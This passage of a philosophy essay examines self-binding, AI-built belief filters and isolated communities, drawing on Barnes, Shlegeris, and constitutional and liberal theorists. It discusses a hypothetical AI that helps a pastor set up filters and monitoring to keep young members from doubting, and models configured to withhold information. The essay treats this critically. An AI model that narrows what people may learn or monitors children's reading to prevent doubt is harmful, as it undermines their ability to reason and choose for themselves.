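If a fifth of voters oppose a reform and bind themselves against changing their minds, its supporters need 62.5% of the rest to reach half the vote. If two-fifths do, they need about 83%. People have always been free to ignore arguments, and most would object to a law that made them listen. But self-binding also burdens the other voters and anyone the reform would have helped, and they never agreed to it.

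### Isolated communities

Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, gave an early account of how such choices could divide a society. Movements that keep their members and win new ones tend to grow. They now lose many people because children disagree with their parents and adults meet outsiders. Highly persuasive AI could reduce those losses. It would also give parents more reason to fear that someone else's AI would win over their children, and so to let them see only material that fits the family's beliefs. Barnes thought this could lead to authoritarian rule or to groups too isolated to reason about moral questions together.

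Small changes in the share of children who keep their parents' beliefs make a large difference over time. If 80% of each generation keeps them and nobody else joins, only about 11% of descendants will hold them after ten generations. If 99% keeps them, about 90% will. Every family could choose freely and still help produce a society that none of them wanted.

Barnes was unsure how serious the risk was. She guessed it was about a tenth as large as the risk from AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and called her forecasts of persuasive technology "very made-up". In 2021 she had little evidence that brief political persuasion worked well. The later experiments with chatbots make that part of her worry more plausible, but they don't show that whole communities will cut themselves off.

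In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, described what such a community might look like in the year 3000. He assumed that neither AI nor a small group of people seizes power, and that everyone has enough to live on. He also assumed that governments neither force people to hear other views nor let them close themselves off without limit. Even then, he expected the outside world to become more frightening. Persuading people would take so few resources that everyone would be worth targeting, and AI could invent and test new social movements much faster than people can.

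AI would also make it easier to stay insulated. Religious parents who want to protect their children's faith now have to check books, find a curriculum and live near like-minded families, and their children may later struggle to find work. In the future Shlegeris describes, an AI could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the family's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and monitor everything a child reads. Nobody would need a job. If people stopped dying of old age, the church elders of 2025 could still be in charge a thousand years later, and children in their care could still be learning that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

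Shlegeris imagines how this might begin. A pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect his congregation. It answers that its members will become more faithful if they use AI to defend their faith, and will lose it if they don't. The pastor asks for help, and the AI suggests filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare young people to resist doubt. Some of the congregation follow the plan and keep their faith for a very long time.

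The AI's forecast doesn't include the reason his congregation would lose their faith, which is what the pastor most needs to know. If they would drift away because addictive entertainment filled their evenings, he has good reason to protect them, and many of them might thank him. If they would leave after studying geology and giving it careful thought, he would be protecting them from a change they might well endorse. He also can't consent for them. An adult who hears the forecast and chooses the filter is doing much the same thing as Ruth. One who installs it because the pastor said so has given much weaker consent, and the children have given none.

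Some of Shlegeris's friends expect that people who reflected carefully would want to follow the evidence. He thinks they are generalising from themselves, and that most people would rather give up an AI than a belief central to who they are. He offers no data for this and says he isn't confident in the scenario. Low take-up in most of the self-binding trials and schemes described earlier suggests that few people would insulate themselves unprompted. But a congregation with a leader, a ready-made plan and children in its care is in a very different position from a smoker deciding alone, so its take-up could be higher.

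The problem is not limited to Christians, since secular parents with strong political views could use the same tools. Barnes cites 2016 surveys in which about a quarter of people in Britain and 40% in the United States said they would be unhappy if their child married a supporter of the other main party.

### May AI developers decide what people hear?

Readers of Shlegeris's scenario asked who would supply such an AI. One argued that the rules OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish for their models would prevent it, because the companies ask their models to be objective. Another thought a community's leaders could set up an AI that withheld whatever conflicted with their teaching, because under OpenAI's rules a model gives more weight to instructions from whoever sets up a service than to instructions from its users. This reader also thought OpenAI meant its rules to let religious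 parents teach their children as they wish. Still, the reader expected companies or governments to find some way to avoid the worst outcomes.

A third reader expected that nobody would be allowed to sell a chatbot that kept people from ever talking to an honest one. Most people would then come across an honest chatbot eventually, and if it cared about them, it could patiently talk them out of a bad situation. Shlegeris replied that an honest chatbot trying to change someone's beliefs looks much like a dishonest one trying to take their money. People who distrust both could reasonably ask their own AI to supervise the conversation.

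Shlegeris also objected to letting developers decide how much of the outside world their users must encounter, or how users must reflect on their beliefs. He called requiring such a policy illiberal, and compared the freedom to use a protective AI with American parents' freedom to homeschool. The third reader accepted the comparison but would be surprised if isolation became common enough to divide society.

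Developers have options between permitting everything and prescribing what people must hear. A company could let Ruth block a subject but refuse to make its AI lie if she asked about it directly. It could also require a label on every filter so that the person using it knows it exists, who set it and how to turn it off. Mill thought the state could require a warning label on poison, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. A label on a filter would be a similarly small imposition, and nobody can consent to a filter she doesn't know about. But a label won't help someone who has learned to fear what the filter blocks.

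### Nations and congregations

A congregation that votes to filter its members' AI systems might claim to be binding itself, as many people think a nation does when it adopts a constitution. The legal theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutions in this way in *Precommitment and the paradox of democracy* (1988). As Kis summarises his argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), people can't act as a group until they have settled how to make decisions. If every dispute reopened that question, they could never decide anything else. By making the rules hard to change, the founders give later generations a power to act that they would otherwise lack.

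That argument supports fixed rules for how a congregation elects its elders or counts its votes. It gives much weaker support to a filter on what members may learn, because later members who know less will be less able to decide for themselves.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who wrote *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), rejects the comparison with Ulysses. As Kis reports his view, Ulysses could trust his earlier order because he would be out of his mind when he heard the song. When a later majority disagrees with the founders, both sides are of sound mind and hold their views in good faith. Waldron adds that judges must interpret abstract principles, whereas Ulysses's crew only had to follow a definite instruction. He accepts that a nation may panic, but thinks a delay before laws take effect would deal with that.

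Waldron's objections also apply to the congregation. Younger members who doubt their elders' teaching are disagreeing with them, not mad. A filter told to remove whatever weakens faith would have to make judgements more like a judge's than a sailor's. A two-month delay like Ruth's would be easier to defend, since members who wanted to remove the filter could still do so after waiting.

Kis replies to Waldron that people can have good reason to bind themselves even when they are all thinking clearly, if one way of making decisions is more likely to reach the right answer than another. He adds that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, whose members use their own judgement and often disagree with most voters. A congregation could use this reply to claim that its filter leads members to the truth, but a doubter has little reason to believe that unless she can examine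 what the filter removes. She could more easily accept a rule that required members to hear both sides before a vote.

Elster quotes Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to a king who tells his judges to disobey any order that breaks the established laws. The comparison fits a king who gives this instruction and later obeys it himself better than it fits his successors, who never gave it. Elster's doubts about the comparison came partly from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others. SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* reports his objection that a constitutional assembly mainly restricts future generations, who agreed to nothing. Germany's constitution goes particularly far, since nobody may amend its protection of human dignity or its core principles of the rule of law.

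Protecting human dignity permanently may be a very good idea. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on constitutional commitment, argues that a genuine commitment need not be self-imposed. But if the people under a rule never chose it, its defenders have to show that it is good or fair, because they can't say that those people bound themselves.

### The right to leave

Suppose a congregation of 200 adults votes by 140 to 60 to install the filter. The majority has bound itself, but it has also imposed the filter on the other 60. In forty years, most members may have grown up with it. Mill made the same point about democracy when he observed that the "people" who hold power are not always the people subject to it.

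The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a liberal society should let groups live by their own rules, even illiberal ones, as long as their members are free to leave. People who could leave but stay have in some sense accepted the group's authority. He recognises that this freedom means little unless a wider society is willing to take in people who leave.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and grow up expecting to obey. As women, they may lack the money or confidence to leave, and some never seriously consider it. She also thought it unfair to make a woman choose between her rights and her family, religion and home.

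A filter strengthens Okin's criticism because it can affect whether someone wants to leave as well as whether she can. A girl with little schooling may still know that other people live differently, but with a good enough filter, she might know only what her AI tutor told her about them.

| Member | Did she choose the filter? | What a right to leave can do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Adult who voted for it | Yes | Lets her change her mind, if she still hears of alternatives |
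| Adult who voted against it | No | Frees her, if leaving doesn't cost her her home or family |
| Adult who joined later | Yes, if someone explained it first | Lets her change her mind, if she still hears of alternatives |
| Child | No | Very little until she is older and knows what is outside |

A congregation could give adults a better way out by letting them turn off the filter without leaving the church. This would also test whether the group was really binding itself, since members who wanted the filter would keep it.

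Children need more than permission to leave. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains why even opponents of paternalism towards adults usually accept it for the young, who lack the knowledge and experience to make meaningful choices. Parents may therefore shield a small child from manipulative AI, and in a world like the one Shlegeris describes, they might be failing her if they didn't. But her lack of knowledge and experience also limits what they may do, because a filter that keeps her ignorant keeps her from becoming able to choose.

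Mill thought people confuse parents' freedom to run their own lives with a right to control their children's. He wanted the state to require an education for every child without providing most of it. Each year, public examiners would check what children had learned. On religion and other disputed subjects, they would ask only what people believe and on what grounds, so a child could pass without professing any of those beliefs. Under this scheme, the homeschoolers of the year 3000 could keep teaching that the Earth is young, but their children would have to know why geologists think it is billions of years old.

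Examinations would not be enough if an AI taught children the geologists' reasons only to mock them. Teenagers could also have regular private conversations with people from outside, and some money in their own names. Their filters could end at eighteen unless they chose to renew them. Some parents would see this as an attack on their faith, and it does expose their children to ideas they would rather keep out. But they would still have years to teach what they believe, and an eighteen-year-old who renewed the filter after hearing other views would be making a choice her parents could not have made for her.

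Ruth could face the same issue at home, since her adviser also helps with her children's schooling. She might tell it never to question charitable giving in front of them. This would do little harm to a ten-year-old, who will hear plenty of other opinions at school. But a sixteen-year-old who wanted to argue about giving with the adviser should be able to, even though Ruth has chosen not to do so herself.
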